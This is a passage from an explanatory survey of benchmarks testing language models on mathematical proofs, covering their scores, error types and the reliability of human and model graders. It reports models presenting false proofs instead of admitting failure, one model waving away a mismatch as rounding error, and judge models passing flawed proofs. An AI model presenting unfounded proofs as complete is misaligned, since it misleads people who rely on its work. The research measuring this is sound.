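QEDBench's 272 problems range from upper-undergraduate to early graduate level. They cover analysis, complex analysis, abstract algebra, discrete mathematics, probability, ordinary differential equations, number theory, combinatorics, algorithms and graph theory. Gonzalez and colleagues tested five models, the newest available when the grading began. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best, with an average score of 0.91 and a pass rate of 86.4%. GPT-5 Pro followed with 0.84 and 76.8%. Across all five models, 67.7% of the proofs passed.

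Scores vary widely between fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem in differential equations but only 27.3% in combinatorics and 15.8% in graph theory. Gemini 3.0 Pro also passed every differential-equations problem and did worst in combinatorics, at 72.7%. GPT-5 Pro's average fell to 0.72 in discrete mathematics and 0.74 in graph theory. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had the lowest of these results, 9.1% in combinatorics, but DeepSeek built it to write Lean proofs rather than ordinary prose.

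Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between following a template and constructing something new. For example, proving that every solution of y′ = −y³ tends to zero as t grows follows a template that anyone who has taken the course knows. Unless y is always zero, separating the variables and integrating gives 1/y² = 2t + c, so y tends to zero.

Many proofs in combinatorics have no such recipe. For example, a whole number can be written as a sum of odd numbers in as many ways as a sum of distinct numbers, ignoring order. For 5, the sums of odd numbers are 5, 3+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1, and the sums of distinct numbers are 5, 4+1 and 3+2. One proof uses a reversible rule that turns each sum of the first type into one of the second. The rule merges equal numbers in pairs until no two are equal, so 3+1+1 becomes 3+2, and 1+1+1+1+1 becomes 2+2+1 and then 4+1. The reverse rule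 splits even numbers in half until only odd ones remain. Nothing in the problem suggests this rule. A model could recall it because the theorem is famous, but for an unfamiliar identity it would have to invent a rule.

This explanation is plausible, but the data don't rule out others. The problems in different fields may not be equally hard. QEDBench's bibliography lists an introductory textbook on differential equations and a graduate text on graph theory, so the perfect scores in differential equations may partly reflect easier exercises. Some of the sets are also small. The combinatorics percentages are consistent with a set of 11 problems, or a multiple of 11. If there were only 11, a single proof would change a score by about 9 points.

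The differences between models within graph theory are harder to dismiss, because all of them faced the same 19 problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 17, o3-deep-research 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3, so graph theory can't have been beyond language models in general, even in late 2025. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that results depend on how many proofs from a field a model saw in training. That may be part of it, but leading developers presumably have access to much the same textbooks and papers, so differences in later training probably matter as well.

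Average scores and pass rates also diverge by field. In analysis, models often averaged around 0.88, but their pass rates were lower than this might suggest because many proofs scored 0.75. These proofs had a sound structure but a subtle gap that made them invalid.

Differences between fields also make the fall on ProverBench harder to interpret. Graph theory accounts for 14 of its 45 qualifying-exam problems but only 3 of the 200 undergraduate ones. Probability, statistics and differential equations together account for 88 of the undergraduate problems and don't appear as categories in the qualifying-exam set. For a model as weak in graph theory as Claude Sonnet 4.5, this change of subject alone would cause a large fall, even if the problems in each field were no harder. The explanation is less convincing for Gemini, because Gemini 3.0 Pro's pass rate in graph theory, 89.5%, was slightly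 above its overall rate, yet its successor had one of the largest falls on ProverBench. The qualifying-exam problems are probably harder too, but the effects of difficulty and subject mix can't be separated without scores for each subject.

### Graph theory and randomized algorithms

GTBench has 63 graph theory problems, but only 11 require graduate-level proofs. These come from the exercises in Diestel's *Graph Theory*, a standard graduate textbook. Three experienced university teachers and an older model, GPT-4o, graded every proof without knowing which model had written it. GPT-5 scored 81% on the teachers' grades and 82%, or 9 of the 11, on GPT-4o's. The teachers scored the other models far lower, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 21%, Mistral Large 3 at 12%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9% and Llama 3.3 at 0%. Several of these are small or inexpensive models, so the test doesn't show what the strongest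 models of June 2026 could do.

The models had the most trouble with a problem about odd cycles (closed loops with an odd number of edges) in graphs that stay connected after any two vertices are removed. All five models had at least one proof rejected. They generally identified the right lemma but failed to construct the four cycles that the proof needs, which fits the idea that construction is the difficult part.

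GPT-5 did worse on an easier part of the benchmark than on the graduate proofs. It scored 57% on 21 undergraduate problems, which mostly involved tracing algorithms and checking the properties of specific graphs. Nader and colleagues found that models usually chose the right method but made a mistake in applying it, such as miscounting edges, and a single mistake in a long hand calculation makes the answer wrong. Proofs are therefore not always harder for a model than problems with checkable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the more familiar pattern, scoring 38% on the undergraduate problems and 9% on the graduate proofs.

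To test for memorisation, an expert altered nine problems so that the published solutions no longer applied. Accuracy across the five models fell only from 60.0% to 56.7%, which could be due to chance. GPT-5 solved all nine altered problems, while Mistral, Gemini and Llama each did worse than on the originals. However, none of the nine came from the graduate proofs.

The fourth test, from *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used 253 exercises from *Randomized Algorithms*, a 1995 textbook by Motwani and Raghavan about algorithms that make random choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 66.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 62.1%, GPT-5 47.4% and Grok 4 33.2%.

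Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top-scoring model, also graded the proofs, including its own. People reviewed a random 20% of its verdicts, and the team accepted the grading if the reviewers disagreed with no more than a fifth of that sample. Claude led Gemini by only 4.3 percentage points, so this check is too loose to establish which of them was better.

Time limits also affected the ranking. A model had 300 seconds to return a proof and, if it failed to, could try again with up to 1,200 seconds. Missing proofs counted as failures. Grok 4 failed to return 133 proofs, Gemini 53 and Claude only a handful. Of the proofs returned, the grader accepted 79% of Gemini's, 70% of Grok's, 68% of Claude's and 52% of GPT-5's. (The paper's totals for Claude add up to 262 exercises rather than 253, so these shares use its figures for individual chapters.) The shares probably overstate how well the slower models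 did, since their missing proofs are likely to be for harder exercises, but they show that Grok 4's low score was mostly due to the time limits.

Chapters 2, 6, 8, 10 and 12 contain 115 of the 253 exercises but account for 67 of Claude's 79 incorrect proofs and 39 of Gemini's 43. These chapters may be harder, but all five are even-numbered and the researchers had divided the work by chapter, so some of the difference may come from how different people prepared the problems or ran the models. The chapter results are therefore weak evidence about which topics are difficult for models.

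### Comparing the scores

The table shows the best result on each test. The GTBench row covers only its graduate proofs and uses the teachers' grades.

| Test | Level | Problems | Grader | Best score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverBench, undergraduate | Undergraduate | 200 | Trained language model | 64.5% | GPT-5.5 | 2026, revised version |
| ProverBench, qualifying exam | Graduate | 45 | Trained language model | 48.9% | GPT-5.5 | 2026, revised version |
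| QEDBench | Upper undergraduate to early graduate | 272 | 48 experts | 86.4% passed, average 0.91 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | February 2026 |
| GTBench | Graduate | 11 | Three experts | 81% | GPT-5 | June 2026 |
| *Randomized Algorithms* exercises | Graduate | 253 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with human spot checks | 66.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | December 2025 |

Scores in different rows can't be compared. Gemini 3 Pro passed 86.4% of the problems on QEDBench but only 62.1% of the textbook exercises. It scored well above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on QEDBench and below it on the exercises. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 46.5% and 17.8% on the two halves of ProverBench, though Google's models are very unlikely to have become that much worse at proofs in a few months.

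The benchmarks differ in the difficulty and subject of their problems and in their standard for a valid proof. The experts who annotated proofs for AdvancedMathBench called a proof fully correct only if it had no errors, even small ones that are easy to repair, and ProverBench's grader learned from their annotations. On QEDBench, the same small error might lower a proof's score by only a tenth of a point, and the proof would still pass. But QEDBench limited output to 16,384 tokens, a quarter of ProverBench's limit, and gave zero to a model that still had no proof after several tries. Test size also matters, since nine successful proofs out of 11 would be unsurprising for a model with a true success rate of either 60% or 95%.

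Comparisons within a row are safer because the models faced the same problems and graders. But the best models in the table are now old, and none of the four tests appears to have public scores for models released since August 2026. Newer models have done much better on the 100 research-level questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 was correct in 15% of its runs on these questions. In a September 2026 rerun with one attempt per question, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 and GPT-6 Astra solved 91.

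Vals AI lists both of these models at 99% or higher on machine-checked graduate proofs. Experts have also reviewed written proofs by newer systems, but for harder problems. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), thirty specialists reviewed five systems' attempts at ten unpublished research problems for a test released in October 2026. The best models of December 2026 would therefore probably score well above GPT-5.5's 48.9% on the qualifying exams.

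## How proofs by language models go wrong

A proof can fail because of one bad line or because the model tried to prove the wrong statement. Benchmarks usually score both failures the same, although a bad line is much easier to repair. Researchers have sorted failed proofs by type for models from 2025 on a mostly school-level problem set, and for models from 2026 on the university problems of ProverBench.

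### Ten types of error

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reasoning models released by mid-2025 on 200 proof problems from exams, textbooks, contests and websites. The set, RFMDataset (for "reveal failure modes"), has 140 problems at school level and 60 at undergraduate level. Each model wrote one proof per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs and marked which of ten types of error each faulty one contained. OpenAI's o1 and the first version of DeepSeek's R1 did worst, with 14.0% of their proofs correct, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 59.5%.

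The table gives an example of each type and its share of the faulty proofs, averaged over the ten models. The last column shows the figures from GPT-5, which graded the same proofs as a check. Many proofs contained several errors, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Error | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | Proving only one direction of "A if and only if B" | 54% | 74% |
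| Invalid step | Concluding from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d | 44% | 48% |
| Vague argument | "The series obviously converges because the terms get smaller" | 32% | 64% |
| Hidden assumption | Differentiating a function after establishing only that it is continuous | 28% | 65% |
| Invalid construction | Defining f(x) = 1/x for every real x, including 0 | 8% | 15% |
| Overgeneralisation | Checking n = 1, 3 and 5, then claiming the result for every n | 7% | 16% |
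| Neglected boundary | Calling √x differentiable on [0, 1] without checking x = 0 | 7% | 13% |
| Circular reasoning | Proving that AB + BC > AC in a triangle because a straight line is the shortest path | 5% | 3% |
| Weaker claim | Proving that the terms of a series tend to 0 when the task is to prove that it converges | 3% | 11% |
| Missed case | Assuming that a function is always positive, always zero or always negative | 1% | 4% |
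| Other | A typo in a formula | 13% | 11% |

Both judges found the same four types of error most often, and these were the most common at every level of difficulty. But Gemini found incomplete proofs in 34% of the failures on the easiest problems and 60% on the hardest.

The exact percentages are much less certain. Six of the researchers checked 240 of Gemini's verdicts and mostly agreed with them (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they compared only whether each proof was correct, not which errors it contained. GPT-5 gave most models scores similar to Gemini's but found vague arguments and hidden assumptions about twice as often. The error categories also overlap. Guo and colleagues give replacing "A if and only if B" with "A implies B" as an example of a weaker claim and proving only one direction of an equivalence as an example of an incomplete proof, so a judge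 could put the same flaw under either heading.

The human judges of the Open Proof Corpus, who graded contest proofs, found similar mistakes. In one proof, R1 tried to show that

(a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1) ≥ 2

for positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1. It correctly showed that the left-hand side is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c, and that S is at least 3. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so this lower bound is at most 2. R1 concluded that it was at least 2. The inequality is true, but R1 hadn't proved it.

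Grok 3 mini overgeneralised on a problem about all acute triangles. It considered an equilateral triangle, where the claim is easy, and then calculated with one other triangle. The numbers didn't quite match the claim, and it attributed the difference to rounding errors. It then cited "the symmetry of the configuration" and concluded that the result held for every acute triangle.

### A proof that misses a case

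One of the faulty proofs that Guo and colleagues printed is o4-mini's attempt at a theorem from school geometry. A circle has centre O and a chord AB that doesn't pass through O. A point C lies on the circle, on the same side of AB as O. The task is to prove that angle ACB is half of angle AOB.

o4-mini began by drawing the radii OA, OB and OC. Since OA = OC, triangle OAC has equal angles at A and C, which o4-mini called x. Since OB = OC, triangle OBC has equal angles at B and C, which it called y. All of this is correct.

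The proof fails in the next line, where angle ACB is set equal to x + y. This holds only when O lies inside angle ACB. If C is close enough to A or B, O lies outside the angle, x and y overlap, and angle ACB is the difference between them.

Suppose angle AOB is 80° and C lies 50° past B on the circle, so angle BOC is 50° and angle AOC is 130°. Then x = 25° and y = 65°. The formula x + y gives 90°, but angle ACB is 65° − 25° = 40°. The rest of the proof depends on the three angles at O adding to 360°, but here they add to only 260°.

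This is more than a rare exception. With angle AOB at 80°, C can lie anywhere on an arc of 280°, and O is inside angle ACB for only 80° of that arc. The proof therefore covers less than a third of the possible positions. Repairing it takes one more line. When O is outside the angle and C is nearer to B,

angle AOB = angle AOC − angle BOC = (180° − 2x) − (180° − 2y) = 2(y − x),

which is twice angle ACB, and the other side works the same way.

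### Fatal and recoverable errors

The severity of a mistake depends on how much of the proof relies on it, so Kong and colleagues had their experts classify errors in the proofs they annotated for AdvancedMathBench as fatal or recoverable. A fatal error breaks the overall argument or leaves the conclusion unproved. A recoverable error is a local flaw, such as a slip in notation or a small missing justification, that a minor correction can fix without changing the proof's strategy.

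One of the annotated proofs contains both. The problem is to show that the circle has the smallest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area and don't cross themselves. The model looked for curves whose perimeter does not change, to first order, under small deformations that preserve the area, a property that any shortest curve must have. In step 5, it derived that such a curve has constant curvature λ. The sign is wrong because the model used a normal pointing to the right of the curve, while its formula assumes one pointing to the left. The curvature is −λ, which is still constant, so the error is recoverable.

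The fatal error is in step 9, where the model concluded that the circle is the shortest curve. It had shown that if a shortest curve exists, it must be a circle, but it had not proved that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every other positive whole number has a square larger than itself, so if there is a largest one, it must be 1. Jakob Steiner's nineteenth-century proofs of the theorem about circles had the same gap.

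A grader who stopped at the first mistake would have reported the sign error in step 5 and missed the fatal error after it. Kong and colleagues therefore asked their experts to read the whole proof and record the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. The experts ignored later errors because the argument had already failed.

It isn't always clear whether an error is fatal. o4-mini's proof about the circle leaves most cases unproved, which suggests a fatal error, but one more line in the same style would fix it. Kong and colleagues had annotators flag uncertain cases like this for discussion.

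### Telling models to check their work

If many errors are careless, a model might avoid them by checking its proof before submitting it. Guo and colleagues tested this with three models and three sets of instructions. In the first set, they told the model to write a draft, check the logic of every step, and repeat until it found no errors. In the second, they told it to be completely rigorous, avoid words like "obvious", and prove any non-trivial theorem it used. The third combined both.

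| Model | No extra instructions | Check each step | Be rigorous | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 (ByteDance) | 24.5% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 21.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| R1, May 2025 version (DeepSeek) | 37.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The largest gain and the largest loss were both 4.5 percentage points, or 9 problems out of 200, and each model attempted each problem only once per prompt, so chance could explain most of these changes. Guo and colleagues also calculated a "best" score for each model by choosing its most successful prompt separately for middle-school, high-school and undergraduate problems. These scores are 2.5 to 4.5 points above each model's best result with a single prompt, but choosing prompts after seeing the results would raise the score even if the prompts had no effect.

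Reasoning models already do some checking without being told to, which may be why the instructions helped so little. The rigour prompt could also have made the task harder, because it required proofs of theorems that a solver could otherwise cite.

### How the errors change in stronger models

Some newer models give fewer vague arguments than their predecessors but make more invalid steps. On the RFMDataset, 55% of the faulty proofs by OpenAI's o1 contained a vague argument, compared with 18% for its successor o3, while the share with invalid steps rose from 35% to 64%. Although o3 failed less often overall, the pattern also holds as a share of all proofs, with vague arguments falling from about 47% to 12% and invalid steps rising from about 30% to 43%. GPT-5's grading shows the same pattern. One possible reason is that a more explicit proof has more definite steps that a judge can call false.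 But DeepSeek's R1 improved on both counts between January and May 2025, so the rise in invalid steps wasn't inevitable.

The best evidence on later models is the error count on ProverBench. Kong and colleagues compared the failed proofs of two models, assigning each proof to a single type of error. GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting was their best prover. Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, solved 27.0% of the undergraduate problems and 16.7% of the qualifying-exam problems.

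| Group | Error | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Wrong aim, such as trying to refute a true statement | 27 | 36 |
| Strategy | Misread problem | 14 | 12 |
| Assumptions | Unjustified assumption | 10 | 16 |
| Assumptions | Misapplied theorem | 2 | 1 |
| Reasoning | Unjustified leap | 13 | 41 |
| Reasoning | Circular reasoning | 4 | 11 |
| Reasoning | False mathematical claim | 8 | 18 |
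| Reasoning | Miscalculation | 1 | 11 |
| Structure | Incomplete argument | 1 | 10 |
| Structure | Wrong reference to an earlier step | 1 | 8 |
| Other | | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | 94 | 177 |

GPT-5.5 made slightly fewer strategy errors than Intern-S2, 41 compared with 48, but they make up a larger share of its failures (43.6% compared with 27.1%) because it made far fewer errors of other kinds. The larger share is therefore not evidence that stronger models are worse at choosing a strategy. Reasoning errors caused 26 of GPT-5.5's failures (27.7%) and 81 of Intern-S2's (45.8%). Miscalculations, incomplete arguments and wrong references together caused only 3 of GPT-5.5's failures and 29 of Intern-S2's.

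Misreading the problem did not become rarer. In one example from the paper, a model replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M, and so left out the case where x goes to minus infinity. In an example of a wrong aim, a model declared a true statement false and tried to construct a counterexample, although the statement follows from the implicit function theorem, a standard result in analysis. A proof with either mistake can fail even if the rest of the reasoning is correct.

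Some of GPT-5.5's 94 failures were probably valid proofs. ProverBench's automatic grader wrongly rejects about a fifth of valid proofs, and at that rate 35 to 40 of the 94 would be valid. The true number may be lower, because that rate was measured on unusually hard cases. There is no way to tell which categories these proofs were placed in, so small differences in the table mean little. The large falls in reasoning and structural errors are more reliable.

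Guo and colleagues counted every error in a proof, while Kong and colleagues counted only one, so the two studies also don't show that incomplete proofs fell from 54% of failures in 2025 to 1% in 2026. Most of the difference must come from how the researchers counted, because even the much weaker Intern-S2 has just 5.6% of its failures in the "incomplete argument" row.

GPT-5.5's remaining errors were mostly wrong aims, misread problems, unjustified leaps and assumptions, and false claims. Miscalculations and unfinished arguments had become rare. The mix may differ again in the later GPT-6 models.

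### Admitting failure

When a model can't find a proof, admitting this is more useful than giving a false proof, because nobody has to search for the mistake. The prompt for the Open Proof Corpus explicitly instructed models to state when they were unsure of a step or didn't know how to prove an intermediate result, and described this as much preferable to an incorrect claim.

Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions by six language models and found only 114 in which the model admitted that it couldn't solve the problem. o3 wrote 109 of these, and the other five models together wrote 5. Even o3 gave a false proof more often than it admitted failure. Benchmarks that mark proofs only as correct or incorrect give no credit for such admissions, so o3 looks better by this measure than by its proof scores.

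In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, a geometry problem, usually when it seemed to be stuck. It did so even in a solution to a problem about contestants queuing outside a restaurant. None of the other models did this.

Gemini came closer to an admission on one of the RFMDataset problems, which was to prove that

eˣ ln x + 2eˣ⁻¹/x > 1

for every x > 0. After a long and unsuccessful analysis, it wrote that it could not prove the strict inequality and was "stuck in this loop". It then ended by giving the inequality as its final answer, as if the problem had asked for a formula.

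The proof it missed is short. Multiplying both sides by the positive quantity xe⁻ˣ gives x ln x > xe⁻ˣ − 2/e. The minimum of the left side is −1/e, reached only at x = 1/e, and the maximum of the right side is also −1/e, reached only at x = 1. Since these points differ, the left side is always larger.

Models have since become more likely to label a final answer as a guess when it is one, as GPT-6 Astra did on MathArena. But this may be easier than detecting a gap in the middle of a proof.

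### Flawed problems and false theorems

Sometimes the right response is to reject the problem. A question that gives x² + y² = 25 and asks for x + y has no single answer, and a solver should point this out rather than choose one. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this with 99 flawed problems. Contributors submitted them for a new benchmark, and reviewers rejected them because they contained contradictions, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. The flaws were therefore unintentional. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw.

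Eleven models attempted each flawed problem three times, along with 340 sound problems at graduate and research level that ask for a final answer. The table shows six of the models. The first two score columns are averages over the three attempts.

| Model | Sound problems solved | Flaws identified | Flaws identified at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
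| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

On average, no model identified the flaw in more than half of its attempts. Models that solved more of the sound problems were not reliably better at finding flaws. GLM-5 solved less than a third as many sound problems as Gemini 3 Pro but found more flaws. A model that objected to every problem would score 100% on the flawed ones, so a high score could partly reflect a general tendency to object.

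GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in nearly three-quarters of the problems, and GPT-5 in over three-fifths (last column). These models could often recognise that something was wrong, but not reliably. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help them find flaws, but it did help on the sound problems. With medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b solved 18.5% of the sound problems at least once in three attempts, compared with 29.7% with high effort and five times the token limit.

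BrokenMath, a benchmark from 2025, applies a similar test to proofs by giving models false theorems to prove. Trying to prove a false theorem is the opposite of GPT-5.5's mistake on ProverBench, where it sometimes tried to refute true ones. Making a model more sceptical could reduce the first error but increase the second, so a fair test of its judgement needs both true and false statements.

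## Who decides whether a proof is valid

A proof's score depends on who grades it, because graders miss errors and apply different standards. GPT-5.5's score of 48.9% on qualifying-exam problems therefore depends partly on the grader. Human experts, general-purpose language models and specially trained models have all graded proofs, and researchers have measured how often each is wrong.

### Human graders

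The usual way to test human graders is to give two of them the same proofs and check how often they agree. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the 90.4% agreement in the Open Proof Corpus implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because a flaw that is easy for one judge to miss is easy for the other to miss too. If 3% of the proofs contain a subtle flaw that both judges miss, those proofs count as agreements, and each judge's true error rate is about 8%.

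Most of those proofs were for high-school contest problems. At research level, Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians grade the same solutions to 18 of their questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. On a scale from 0 to 3 for overall progress, two graders gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. They agreed much more often on whether the end result was correct (93.7% of comparisons) than on whether the solution contained incorrect logic (66.7%). Two people guessing at random on either yes-or-no question would agree half the time.

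*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) gives three reasons why mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid: standards of rigour change over time, readers differ in competence, and some readers miss mistakes. Calculus demands far more rigour now than when it was invented, while other methods need less explanation than they once did because they have become familiar. Clear grading rules can settle questions about standards, but a tired judge may still miss a sign error.

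### What a proof may leave out

Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges to accept a proof if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points available at an olympiad. An accepted proof could contain a small, easily fixed calculation error, miss an edge case that is easy to settle, or skip a step that takes little thought. The judges had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, extended a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that they couldn't quickly find online. The models had been told not to skip steps, so if one called a hard step "trivial", the judges were to assume that it couldn't derive the step.

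AdvancedMathBench is stricter than the Open Proof Corpus. In the proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter, the model made a harmless sign error in step 5 and a fatal error in step 9. If step 9 had been sound, the proof would probably have passed under the Open Proof Corpus's rules, but Kong and colleagues would not have counted it as fully correct because of the sign error.

Sometimes nobody has written the convention down. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a proof about kernel matrices, which are common in statistics and machine learning. The proof inverted each diagonal entry of the matrix. An automatic checker flagged this as a flaw because the problem required only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on the diagonal. The human expert had accepted the proof because commonly used kernels have positive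 diagonals. The checker was right about the problem as written, but most specialists would side with the expert.

### Language models as judges of contest proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested 13 language models as judges on 292 proofs from their corpus. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs when it judged each one once, and on 90.8% when it took the majority verdict of five judgments. Two human judges agree with each other about as often.

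The human verdicts contain errors, so a perfect judge would match only about 95% of them. If GPT-5's errors are independent of the human ones, its 90.8% match rate means it was right about 95% of the time, the same as a human judge.

Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would be 64% accurate. GPT-4.1 was 61.4% accurate, slightly below that baseline.

The researchers also compared how well four models judged their own proofs and one another's. Three of the four were least accurate when judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3, for example, judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly. A model that misses a mistake while writing a proof may well miss it again while reading, which could be another reason why telling models to check their work helped so little in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism towards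 proofs by models from the judge's own family, but only one of their seven judges, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had also written some of the proofs.

An inexpensive model can be a good judge of contest proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used 1,000 expert-graded proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems and gave each judge a reference solution. On a sample of 200 proofs, the open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts' pass or fail decision 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time. The sample is too small to show which was better, and gpt-oss-120b's agreement ranged from about 83% to 88% in repeat runs. However, gpt-oss-120b cost $0.0016 per proof, compared with $0.162 for Opus.

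Grayzel then combined three cheap judges into a panel and tested it on all 1,000 proofs. When a proof needed two of the three votes to pass, the panel accepted 91.2% of the proofs that the experts had passed and rejected about 84% of those they had failed (calculated from the published figures). When all three judges had to agree, the panel accepted only 77.7% of the proofs that the experts had passed but rejected about 93% of those they had failed. The experts had still failed roughly one in seven of the proofs that the panel accepted unanimously.

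### Judging university proofs

VerifierBench, the proof-checking half of AdvancedMathBench, has 888 proofs written by models, each with an expert's verdict and explanation. The model under test must classify each proof as valid or invalid and give reasons, without access to a reference solution.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid proofs that a judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

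balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates. A judge that accepts every proof has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, so its balanced F1 is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%.

Kong and colleagues also calculated a stricter TNR that depends on the judge's reasons. A judge gets full credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it finds the errors that the expert found, and half credit if it rejects the proof for the wrong reason. A language model compares the judge's explanation with the expert's, and its assessments matched human ones 96.7% of the time. The table shows five of the eleven judges, and balanced F1 uses the stricter TNR.

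| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Stricter TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, "xhigh" setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9 |

DeepSeek scored highest, at 65.1. Most judges had much more trouble rejecting invalid proofs than accepting valid ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, 99 of which had errors of reasoning or structure. GPT-5.5 makes far fewer of these errors than weaker models when it writes proofs itself, but it still misses them in other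 models' proofs.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven judges on the proofs in QEDBench. The human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the most reliable judge overall, but it passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, so about 21% of its verdicts were wrong. GPT-5's score on GTBench's graduate proofs was likewise almost the same whether teachers or GPT-4o graded them, but Nader and colleagues found only moderate to substantial agreement on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 between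 GPT-4o and two of the experts.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the field. On QEDBench's scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalised routine steps that experts take for granted. Combinatorics was also one of the fields where models wrote the worst proofs, so a lenient judge would have hidden much of that weakness.

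Telling GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise the use of advanced theorems did not bring its scores closer to the experts'. The correlation between them fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. When Qwen and Llama acted as judges, they tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

### Why judges seem so much better at contest proofs

Much of the gap between an accuracy of 90.8% on contest proofs and a best balanced F1 of 65.1 on university proofs comes from how the tests work rather than from a drop in ability.

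VerifierBench leaves out easy cases because Kong and colleagues had a model check each proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. The Open Proof Corpus was not filtered this way, so it includes proofs with obvious mistakes. VerifierBench also counts a proof with one small slip as incorrect, so a contest grader might also have passed some of the "invalid" proofs that judges accepted.

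The measures of a judge's accuracy also differ. On QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that experts failed, but the published rates imply that it agreed with the experts' pass or fail decision on about 82% of all proofs. Experts failed fewer than a third of the proofs, so these mistakes lowered its accuracy by only 12 percentage points. Its accuracy would be much lower on a set of mostly invalid proofs.

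The Open Proof Corpus gives the best evidence on how the level of the mathematics affects judging, because its grading rules stay the same. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 84.0% when it judged 560 proofs of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 88.1% to 76.7%, while o4-mini's barely changed. Harder mathematics therefore makes judging harder for some models, though the effect is smaller than in the headline figures.

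With a reference solution, gpt-oss-120b rejected about 82% of the bad proofs in Grayzel's test, and without one it rejected 38.7% of those in VerifierBench. The reference might also have contributed to this difference, but it is probably not the main reason. Grayzel suggests that a reference reduces the work the judge has to do. But when Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges reference solutions, accuracy changed by less than 5 points for every model, and GPT-5's fell slightly.

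Research-level proofs are even harder for general-purpose judges to assess. When the step-level study tested them on 21 such proofs, they missed the flawed statements and rejected valid proofs over nonexistent gaps or notation that any specialist would understand.

### A grader trained on expert labels

Kong and colleagues needed a better judge to score ProverBench, so they trained one from the open model Intern-S2-Preview. Unlike the judges on VerifierBench, it is given a reference solution, and it is told to accept other valid methods.

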